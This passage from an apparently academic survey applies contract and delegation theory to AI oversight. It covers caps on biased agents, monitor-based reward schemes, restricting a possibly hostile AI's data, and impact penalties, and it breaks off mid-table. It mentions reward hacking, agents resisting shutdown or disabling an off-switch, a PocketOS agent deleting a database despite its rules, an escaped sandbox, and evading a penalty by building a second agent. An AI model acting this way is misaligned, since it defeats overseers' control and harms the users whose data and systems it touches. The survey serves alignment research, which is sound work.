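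Limited liability also means something different in AI training. A designer can use negative rewards to penalise harms she detects. But these penalties do not compensate her as a payment would, and she cannot sell the firm to the AI.

It is also unclear what corresponds to the agent's cost, or whether a trained model maximises anything. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take the economist's position that a model need only behave *as if* it were maximising something. They adapt the multitask model to AI training by giving the agent a fixed budget of effort to spread over several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent weights a covered dimension by λ times its weight in the evaluation plus 1 − λ times its true importance,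 and an uncovered dimension by only 1 − λ times its true importance. A researcher would estimate λ by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

They prove that such an agent puts less effort than it should into uncovered dimensions. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, only one is covered, its weight equals its true importance, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The uncovered dimension should get half the effort, but it gets a fifth if λ is 0.5 and about 1 per cent if λ is 0.9. Lowering λ corresponds to weakening the incentive. It always helps here, but only because they assume that any part of the agent's motivation that doesn't come from the evaluation is directed at the principal's true goals. An agent could just as well have acquired other preferences.

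Imperfect maximisation is a manageable problem. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a principal who knows all the agent's actions but not which one it will take among those within δ of its best. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, she can limit her loss to 2√δ − δ by shifting the payments towards a share of her own reward. This limit is 0.19 when δ is 0.01, so a slightly careless agent can still cause a large loss. The effect is milder in Carroll's example, where the guarantee drops from 25 to 20 if the agent at a half share may settle for 5 less than its best.

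A more serious difficulty arises when the agent wants something other than its reward. Carroll allows for this to a limited extent by letting some actions have negative costs, meaning that the agent enjoys them. If an unknown action can be worth up to *b* to the agent apart from any payment, the guarantee in the example becomes (10 − √(25 + *b*))². As *b* rises from 0 to 24, the guarantee falls from 25 to 9 and the best share rises to 70 per cent, because the principal must pay enough to outweigh the action's appeal. When *b* reaches 75, no contract guarantees her anything. Carroll therefore calls the model unsuitable for cases where the agent might gain a great deal from bad actions, such as stealing all the output.

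## Limiting the agent's choices when its preferences are unknown

A payment does little to influence an agent that stands to gain far more from something else, but the principal may still be able to limit what the agent can do. In economics, *delegation* means that the principal fixes a set of permitted actions and the agent, which knows more about the situation, picks one of them. A hospital may let a doctor prescribe any drug on an approved list, because the doctor has seen the patient. A longer list makes better use of the doctor's knowledge but gives more room to a doctor who overprescribes.

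Worst-case reasoning about an agent's unknown preferences goes back to Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*. In their model, a landlord pays a worker out of the crop without knowing how much the worker dislikes effort. Suppose the worker needs *ay*² of the crop to make up for the effort of producing *y*, and the landlord doesn't know *a*. A worker who keeps a share *k* produces *k*/(2*a*), which leaves the landlord *k*(1 − *k*)/(2*a*). This is largest when *k* is one half, whatever *a* is. Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that an equal split is still best among a much wider class of payment rules if the landlord judges each rule by the lowest ratio of his gain to what he could have earned had he known how much the worker dislikes effort. In the example above, that ratio is one half.

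Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) applies a worst-case test to delegation, where the principal restricts the agent's actions and pays the agent nothing. Its results concern many decisions at once and are easier to follow after the single-decision case.

### The best cap for a biased agent

Suppose the principal's ideal action is a number θ, the *state*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The state might be the right dose of a drug or the right amount to spend. The agent observes θ and the principal doesn't. Her loss from an action *a* is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The agent's loss has the same form, but its ideal action is higher, at θ + *b*, where *b* is its *bias*.

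The principal sets a cap *c*, no lower than the bias and no higher than 1. If θ is below *c* − *b*, the agent takes the action it wants and her loss is *b*². If θ is higher, the agent takes *c* and her loss is (*c* − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

*L*(*c*) = *cb*² − (2/3)*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³/3.

The slope of this function is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. The cap then equals the average of the states where it binds. For a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, which binds for states between 0.6 and 1. Her average loss is 0.029, compared with 0.040 without a cap and 0.083 if she ignores the agent and always takes the action 0.5.

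The cap sometimes makes both the principal and the agent worse off. If the state is 0.95, for example, both would prefer an action above 0.8. But as *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains, an agent allowed to take higher actions would take them too often.

If the principal doesn't know the bias but has probabilities for it, she can average the slope over the possible biases, and the best cap becomes

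*c* = 1 − √(average of *b*²).

This holds as long as every possible bias is between zero and the resulting cap. Because the formula squares the bias before averaging, uncertainty lowers the cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from 0.8 to 0.717.

| Rule | Loss if bias is 0 | Loss if bias is 0.4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
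| Cap of 0.717 | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| Cap of 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.048 |
| Best cap for each bias, if she knew it | 0 | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Not knowing the bias raises the principal's expected loss from 0.037 to 0.044. She can't avoid this increase by asking the agent how biased it is and setting the cap accordingly, because an agent with a bias of 0.4 would claim to have none in order to escape any cap. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that, under the same condition on the biases, a single cap does at least as well as any menu that assigns the agent a permitted set based on its report. More biased agents want looser limits, but the principal wants tighter limits for them, so the reports don't help her.

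A principal who can't assign probabilities to the agent's bias would use maximin, choosing the cap with the smallest worst-case loss. Her loss at any given cap grows with the bias, so if the bias could be anything from 0 to 0.4, she should set the cap at 0.6, the best cap for a bias of 0.4. This guarantees a loss of at most 0.075, only slightly better than ignoring the agent. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) extends the principle to a principal who also doesn't know how likely the states are. Her best option is then to draw the permitted set at random, using the lottery that would be right if the agent had the largest possible bias.

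These results assume that the agent knows the state. If it must spend effort to learn the state, it may just guess if a cap is the only restriction. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from bias*, find that the best permitted set then has a cap and a gap around the action the agent would favour before investigating. The principal bans that action to make investigating worthwhile for the agent.

### Fixing the total over many decisions

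When the bias is 0.5 or more, the best permitted set for a single decision contains only the action 0.5, so the agent's knowledge goes unused. With two decisions, the principal can fix the sum of the actions and let the agent choose the difference between them. An agent that aims too high by the same amount on both cannot raise one action without lowering the other, so its bias does not affect its choice.

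Frankel shows that fixing the total in this way is the maximin rule when the agent's bias is unknown but constant across decisions, and losses are quadratic. His example is a school that lets a teacher give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0. A strict teacher and a generous one disagree about the average, but once it is fixed, they agree on which pupils should get the higher grades. Both then behave as if they shared the school's preferences, a property Frankel calls *aligned delegation*.

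In the running example, the principal would fix the average of *N* actions at 0.5. If the states are independent, her average loss per decision is 1/(12*N*), however large the bias. This is 0.042 for two decisions and 0.008 for ten, compared with 0.044 under the best single cap. The remaining loss arises when the states happen not to average 0.5. For example, if ten patients all need high doses, the doctor has to give some of them too little to keep the average fixed.

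The budget fails if the agent's preferences differ from the principal's in another way. For example, a teacher who likes to give everyone a B can meet a required average of 3.0 without distinguishing between pupils. When the principal knows only that the agent, like her, prefers higher actions in higher states, Frankel's maximin rule is a ranking. The teacher ranks the pupils, and the school assigns a fixed list of grades from top to bottom. No agent in this class has a reason to misreport the order. In the running example, the principal's loss under ranking is 1/(6(*N* + 1)) per decision, or 0.056 for two decisions and 0.015 for ten. Her loss is larger than under the budget because she can rule out fewer of the agent's possible preferences.

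Frankel's argument that no rule does better than a ranking depends on the possibility that the agent might have extreme preferences, such as caring almost only about keeping every grade low, because some agent like this would exploit any additional freedom. The principal also needs to know how the states are distributed to choose the right list of grades or the right total. Both rules suit agents that make many similar decisions, such as approving claims, better than an agent that makes one unusual decision.

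### When the agent's abilities are unknown too

A principal who deploys an AI system may not know its preferences or what it can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris include both in the agent's *type*, along with its beliefs and the information it will receive. The principal assigns probabilities to the possible types and maximises her average utility rather than her worst-case utility. She commits in advance to a mechanism, a rule that gives the agent recommendations and rewards based on its reports. The mechanism can prohibit an action by giving it a reward of minus infinity, so limiting the agent to a permitted set of actions is a special case.

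The agent in this model can prove any ability it has but cannot prove one it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues use this assumption to prove a *revelation principle*: any outcome the principal can achieve with some mechanism, she can also achieve with one in which the agent reports its type truthfully and then follows her recommendation. She can ask the agent for its type, recommend what that type would have done under the original mechanism, and attach the same rewards. An agent that gained by lying or disobeying under the new mechanism could have gained by the same behaviour under the original one.

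The theorem means the designer need only consider mechanisms that make it worthwhile for agents to be both honest and obedient. Older mechanisms such as auctions mostly need honesty, because the auctioneer carries out the result. An AI agent reports and then acts for itself, so the mechanism must also ensure that it doesn't gain by giving a false report and then ignoring the recommendation. The theorem shows only that honesty and obedience are one equilibrium, and there may be others in which agents behave badly.

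Whether reports about ability help the principal depends on how ability and bias are related. Suppose she knows the bias that comes with each level of ability. If abler agents are less biased, the caps she would like to set rise with ability. No agent can then gain by underreporting its ability, and she does as well as if she knew each agent's ability. If abler agents are more biased, she would like to give them tighter caps, but then they would gain by hiding their ability. Her best option is to set one cap for everyone, which makes the reports useless to her. A policy of granting permissions according to measured ability therefore needs some evidence that abler agents are better aligned.

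Bergemann and colleagues also ask how much the principal gains from an agent that is better aligned or easier to understand. They measure alignment by the average bias she expects and *interpretability* by how little her estimate of the bias varies. This is a narrow measure of interpretability, since research in that field studies the inner workings of AI systems. Without a cap, her average loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, so equal reductions in either term help her equally. The best cap depends only on this sum.

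The losses under the best cap behave differently, as these cases calculated from their formula show. In cases with two possible biases, both are equally likely.

| Possible biases | Average bias | Best cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.776 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.588 | 0.073 |

When the average bias is 0.2, the principal loses less with an agent whose bias is certainly 0.2 than with one whose bias is uncertain. When the average is 0.4, she does slightly better with an agent whose bias could be 0.3 or 0.5 than with one whose bias is certainly 0.4, because the cap limits the damage from a bias of 0.5 while a bias of 0.3 leaves the agent useful. Better alignment therefore makes interpretability more valuable, and better interpretability makes alignment more valuable. These comparisons are between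 different kinds of agent. Learning more about a given agent cannot hurt a principal who is free to ignore what she learns.

The cap also affects which training method the principal should prefer. In one example, lowering the average bias makes the remaining bias harder to predict. A principal who cannot restrict the agent does best with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. One who will impose the best cap should accept a standard deviation of about 0.20 to bring the average down to 0.28.

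### Rewards that cancel the bias

A cap leaves some loss even when the principal knows the bias exactly, but a reward can remove that loss. If she subtracts 2*ba* from the agent's payoff, an agent with bias *b* chooses *a* = θ, which is what she would choose herself if she could see the state (the *first best*). The reward costs her nothing, but she must know *b* and be able to measure the action precisely.

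Bergemann and colleagues consider a principal who doesn't know *b* but has a second AI system, a monitor, that knows it. The monitor cannot see the state or do the task, and it has its own bias *w*. If it may choose any reward for the agent, it replaces the agent's bias with its own, so the action is θ + *w* and the principal loses *w*². When *w* is 0.1, the loss is 0.01, much less than under any cap in the examples above.

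The principal can do better still by restricting the monitor to a menu of rewards, one for each level of agent bias it might report. Each reward cancels the reported bias for actions between 0 and 1 and prohibits all others, except for two extreme actions far outside that range. She sets the rewards for the extremes so that the agent takes one only if the monitor has misreported. For example, if the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the agent takes the high extreme action in the top tenth of states. The monitor loses more from this than it gains by shifting the agent's other choices toward its own preference, so it reports truthfully and the agent chooses θ. The principal needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. For a limit of 0.1, the extremes must lie above 1.56 and below −0.56.

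This is a strange way to make an agent safe, though the result is elegant, because the principal deliberately leaves two very bad actions open as a threat. The threat is harmless only if the monitor knows the bias exactly. A well-meaning monitor that underestimated the bias by 0.02 would send the agent to the high extreme 2 per cent of the time. In the model this adds about 0.007 to the principal's average loss, but in practice an extreme action might be irreversible.

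Two other schemes use competition between agents. In one, two agents each have their own bias, and the principal knows a decreasing curve that relates the two biases. She can then infer both biases from the gap between the agents' actions, and correct them with a reward that depends on the gap, bringing her loss as close to zero as she likes. The scheme fails if the biases don't lie on a known curve.

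The other scheme scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the other agents' reports. It can bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that agents of different types hold different beliefs about one another, the principal knows which beliefs go with which type, and she can make the rewards as large as necessary. A principal who needs these schemes is unlikely to know that much about her agents, so the schemes are best treated as benchmarks for what free and unlimited rewards could achieve.

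In all of these cases the principal sets the rules once. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the framework to repeated interactions, in which an agent's current behavior can change what it is allowed to do later, so future permissions themselves act as a reward.

### Limiting what the agent knows and how often it acts

The biased agents discussed so far want roughly what the principal wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider an AI that is either fully aligned or trying to do as much harm as it can. The AI decides which patients receive a treatment. The principal gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps, loses 1 for each patient it harms, and gets 0 for each patient left untreated. She knows what share of each group of patients the treatment would help, but she can't tell in advance which patients they are.

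The designer can limit the AI by fixing the share of each group that it treats, which she can check by counting. She can also restrict the data it sees so that nothing in the data predicts success or failure too precisely. She judges each design by how well it does in the best case, where the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as possible, and in the worst case, where the AI is hostile and the data help it do harm.

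Suppose the treatment would help 4/9 of a group. If the AI has unrestricted data and treats 4/9 of the patients, it may pick exactly those who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, or only patients whom the treatment would harm, for a payoff of −4/9. No other treatment rate gives a better tradeoff. Fudenberg and Liang prove that among efficient designs with unrestricted data, raising the best-case payoff by one unit lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit. A principal who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore not use the AI at all.

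The designer can improve this tradeoff by restricting the AI's data. Suppose she withholds information so that every patient the AI can pick has at least a one in three chance of benefiting, but still lets it identify patients who are certain to benefit. She also lowers the treatment rate to 1/6. Her expected payoff is now 1/6 in the best case and −1/18 in the worst, because even a hostile AI must treat some patients who benefit. She risks losing one unit for every three she might gain. If she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8, this design is worth 1/36 to her, compared with −1/9 for the unrestricted one.

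By design, the restriction lets the data show conclusively who will benefit, but not who will suffer, in a group that the treatment probably won't help. In a group that it probably will help, the reverse holds. The protection is strongest where the success rate is close to one half, since the lowest chance of success the principal can impose is never higher than the group's average. In one example, the treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle age group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the principal becomes more cautious, she stops using the AI first for the oldest patients, then the middle group, and last the youngest.

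Limiting how many people are treated matters because the AI might otherwise cause too many people to be treated, as well as the wrong ones. In the first version of the model, which Fudenberg and Liang published in September 2025, the AI reported success rates and the principal treated everyone whose reported rate was at least one half. If the treatment helps 40 per cent of patients, false reports could lead her to treat the other 60 per cent instead, for a payoff of −0.6. If the treatment rate is fixed at 40 per cent, she can lose at most 0.4.

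A principal who cares only about the worst case gains nothing from either limit, since her best design gives the AI no influence. She can justify using the AI only if she gives some weight to the chance that it is aligned. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) works with probabilities and also concludes that trust should vary by task. Delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating a particular kind of decision to a moderately misaligned agent can make sense if its knowledge or abilities exceed the principal's by enough.

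### Harms that nobody named

All of these models assume the principal knows her own utility. Frankel states this explicitly, Fudenberg and Liang fix the payoffs at 1, 0 and −1, and Bergemann and colleagues take the human's payoff as given. If the principal never thought of a harm, it is missing from the formula she uses to choose the permitted set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Suppose the agent has a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, and actions between 0.4 and 0.5 also do unnoticed damage worth 1. The agent takes such an action a tenth of the time, so the average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.129. If only actions above 0.8 did this damage, the same cap would prevent it, even though the principal didn't know about it. A permitted set protects her against unlisted harms only if it excludes the actions that cause them.

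A list of permitted actions can rule out harms the designer did not foresee, whereas a list of forbidden ones generally cannot. The PocketOS agent's rule forbade destructive git commands but left it free to delete the database by other means. Read-only access to the database would have ruled out the deletion and every other change, foreseen or not. But permissions must be narrow, because an agent allowed to run any code can do nearly everything the computer can do. The limit also has to hold in practice, and ROME's sandbox did not. A spending limit rules out harms that cost more than the limit, but not the deletion of a database, which costs almost nothing.

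Narrow permissions also exclude useful actions, and the principal needs to know her utility to decide whether the restriction is worthwhile. In the courier example, she can forbid the Fast plan, and an agent that maximises task value will then take the Careful one. This raises her worst outcome from −22 to −2 but leaves her 4 worse off if disturbance turns out to be harmless. The Fast plan is better for her only if *w* is below 4/3. Delegation helps when the agent knows something relevant that she doesn't, but here she doesn't know how much she minds the disturbance, and the agent has no private knowledge of that.

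## Penalising the agent's impact on the world

A principal who is unsure how much she minds disturbance does not have to forbid the Fast plan. She can leave it open and charge the agent for whatever it upsets. An *impact penalty* extends this idea to changes in general, including changes that nobody thought to list. At each step the agent receives

task reward − λ × (deviation from a baseline).

The principal measures the agent's impact against a *baseline*, which is a state or action, often doing nothing. The number λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of deviation from the baseline. She has to choose the baseline, the measure of deviation and λ, and she can get any of them wrong.

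*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to explain why a penalty may work better than a ban. An agent crossing a room can walk round a vase with little delay, so even a modest penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the time saved by walking through it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette, however much the principal wanted it.

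Impact penalties help when a designer doesn't know her own utility function. She doesn't have to say which changes are bad, because the agent is penalised for all of them. But the penalties work only if the agent can predict what its actions will change and pursues the reward it receives.

### The courier example with a price on disturbance

Suppose the principal in the courier example can measure disturbance correctly and subtracts λ times the disturbance from the task value. The agent then scores 0 for doing nothing, 6 − λ for the Careful plan and 10 − 4λ for the Fast plan. Fast beats Careful when λ is below 4/3, and Careful beats doing nothing when λ is below 6.

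| λ | Plan chosen | True utility if *w* = 0 | If *w* = 3 | If *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4/3 | Fast | 10 | −2 | −22 |
| 4/3 to 6 | Careful | 6 | 3 | −2 |
| Above 6 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's scores are the true utilities with λ in place of *w*, so λ acts as a guess at *w*. The agent picks the best plan if λ and *w* fall in the same row of the table, so a principal who doesn't know *w* doesn't know the right λ. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) similarly interprets λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified.

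A high enough λ does guarantee that the designer ends up no worse off than if the agent had done nothing. If λ is at least *w*, a plan's true utility is never lower than its penalised score, and the agent won't choose a plan that scores below zero, the score for doing nothing. To get this guarantee for every *w* up to 8, however, she needs a λ above 6, and then the agent does nothing. She loses the whole benefit of having an agent, which is 10 if disturbance turns out to be harmless.

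In practice, the designer also has to construct the measure of disturbance that this example takes for granted.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline for measuring the agent's impact is the state of the world when the agent started. This baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that it would not itself cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for departures from that state takes the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), defines it formally. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when rewarded only for the side-effects part of its reward,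 it could do better than by following its default behaviour.

The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

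This baseline may lead the agent to undo its own good work. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so even after collecting the reward, the agent receives a penalty on every step that the vase is whole. It therefore puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that it happens because designers usually reward the completion of a task and not its consequences, although the consequences are often why they wanted it done.

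Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting with the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase and has no reason to put it back. But this comparison misses delayed harm. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. An *inaction rollout* fixes this. The agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing more, and compares that with what would happen if it did nothing from now on.

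Sometimes, though, the agent should prevent harm that its earlier actions would otherwise cause. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so it has no reason to close the door, whereas the original inaction baseline would give it one.

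Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to the inaction baseline. Because the agent might then undo its task, they proposed rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to resist being switched off, since it would lose the continuing reward. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a short window and may undo its effects only within it. The agent could close a door it had just opened, but not reverse a change made years ago, which could do severe harm because people have made decisions that depend on it.

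All these baselines except the starting state treat inaction as harmless, but for some tasks it is not. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) raise the worse possibility that the agent takes its hands off the wheel because that is least disruptive. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. A designer could replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but would have to devise a new one for each kind of task.

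### How to measure the change

Physically, every action changes everything, since it moves atoms that go on to move other atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to describe the world by a very large number of ordinary quantities, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Let *V* be the full list of their values and *X* the event that the AI is switched on. One of their measures of impact is

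*R* = max over *V* of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | not *X*)|,

and the AI maximises *u* − λ*R*, where *u* is its task utility. They put an upper limit on *u* that is fairly easy to approach, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous success. Nobody has to measure the billions of quantities, because the AI works with its own estimates. The hope is that it couldn't gain much power without shifting at least some of them.

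An impact penalty can be based on probabilities so that it excludes effects nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The AI could not have predicted this, so its breakfast choice barely changed the probability of her winning.

The maximum has a weakness. If the AI's actions replaced a thousand equally likely descriptions of the world with a completely different thousand, also equally likely, no single probability would change by more than 0.001. The measure would detect an AI that steered the world to one particular outcome, but not one that changed everything and left the details to chance. Armstrong and Levinstein offer it only as an example and suggest several others. One takes the largest change in expected value across a large set of utility functions, and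 another measures how much evidence a later observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever been on.

Other researchers measure what the agent's action makes impossible. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of a state *y* from a state *x* as the largest expected value of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y* and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. An obvious penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, but that reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. They therefore propose *relative reachability*,

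*d*(*s*, *s*′) = average over all states *x* of max(reach(*s*′, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0),

where *s* is the actual state and *s*′ the baseline state.

A room with a single vase and two places where the agent can stand has four possible states. The agent can reach all four while the vase is whole, since it can break the vase later, but only two once the vase is broken. If γ is 1, the penalty is therefore ½ for breaking the vase and zero for walking round it.

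The measure increases with the amount of damage, but less than one might expect. In a room full of vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking *k* vases is 1 − 2^(−*k*). This is ½ for one vase, ¾ for two and almost exactly 1 for a hundred, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised only about twice as much as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. A designer could use these weights to correct the problem, but she would still be stating part of her utility.

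*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which may be random. For each auxiliary reward *i*, *Q_i*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn from it in the long run after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is

Σ |*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) − *Q_i*(*s*, nothing)| / Σ *Q_i*(*s*, nothing).

The sum below the line keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

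Suppose the agent stands next to a vase that it could break on its next move. One auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole, and another gives 1 for every step that ends with it broken. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step from now on is worth 10.

| Action | Value for "whole" | Value for "broken" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 |
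| Break the vase | 0 | 10 | (10 + 1)/19 = 0.58 |
| Step away | 10 | 8.1 | 0.9/19 = 0.05 |

Nobody has told the agent that whole vases are better, and one of its auxiliary rewards even favours broken ones. Breaking the vase still incurs a heavy penalty, because it removes the option of a whole vase, while waiting keeps both outcomes available. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so Turner and colleagues hope that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the principal's real one. The principal can then correct the reward and lose little.

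A result in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, partly supports this. Suppose the agent can reach each of two states from the other with certainty in at most *k* steps. For any reward that depends on the state and lies between 0 and 1, the best achievable totals from the two states then differ by at most (1 − γ^*k*)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.97 and *k* is 5, this is 4.7 out of a possible 33.3. The limit covers harms the principal never wrote down, but it applies only to changes the agent can reverse. AUP offers no such guarantee, because preserving the auxiliary goals need not preserve the true one.

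The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues argue that this is needed so that the principal can stop the agent. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then avoiding shutdown leaves it more able to achieve the auxiliary goals than doing nothing would, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Naiff and Goel describe a way around this. The penalty measures only what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent could build a second agent and let that one gain power instead.

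The *future-task* method in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper rewards the agent for leaving options open instead of charging it for closing them. They reason that side effects matter because the principal may want something else done later in the same place. In a world without chance, the extra reward is

β*D*(*s*) Σ *F*(*i*) γ^max(*n_i*, *n_i*′).

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be to reach goal *i*, *n_i* is the number of steps to that goal from the actual state, and *n_i*′ is the number from the baseline state. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much later tasks count. Because of the maximum, the agent earns nothing extra for making a goal easier to reach than it would have been anyway, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method never rewards interference in a deterministic world, where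 it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Impact measures based on what remains possible tend not to penalise temporary harm. If the courier agent blocks a driveway for ten minutes and then drives on, every state is as reachable as before. Relative reachability with no discounting would penalise the agent for ruining a lawn but not for blocking the driveway, even if an ambulance had needed to get through.

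### Experiments in small worlds

The first tests used gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five for their 2019 paper, each designed around one side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 from a hidden performance score if it caused the side effect. By default, the agent had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. In the crate world, five random rewards were enough, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others.

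The version of AUP that looks only one step ahead failed in the off-switch world. After a single step of doing nothing, the agent still has time to disable the switch, so disabling it immediately makes little difference to the comparison. In these worlds, an agent with λ above 1 also never finished, however harmless the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty exactly 1, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ.

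Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in their 2018 paper, using the sushi belt, the vase belt and a world with a box in the agent's way. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and AUP made the agent take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions made it put the vase back. The simple reachability penalty failed in the box world under every baseline, because moving the box in any direction was irreversible, so the agent had no reason to prefer the less damaging one. With stepwise inaction, relative reachability and AUP passed all three tests. But for each combination, the researchers tried eight values of λ and kept the one with the best true performance, which a designer who did not know about the harm could not have done.

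Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 experiments by using the largest weight on future tasks that still let the agent do its job. A designer can find this weight without knowing what might go wrong. The experiments also added two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against the walls. The table gives the average number of unwanted outcomes per episode.

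| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural network could handle the puzzle but still caused side effects, about a third as many as an agent with no extra reward.

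### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in larger and less predictable worlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The grid also contains green patterns, which are often fragile and do not affect the reward. To score side effects, the researchers run one copy of the world without the agent and let another continue after the agent has finished. They then sample 1,000 states from each and calculate how far the green cells would have to move to turn one average arrangement into the other. They warn against training on this score, because an agent might learn only to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

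In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used the images it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, in this case to one number. That number had no intended meaning, and it became the auxiliary reward. The agent trained for a million steps to increase it, then for 3.9 million on the task under the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. For comparison, the researchers trained agents without a penalty using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

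| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
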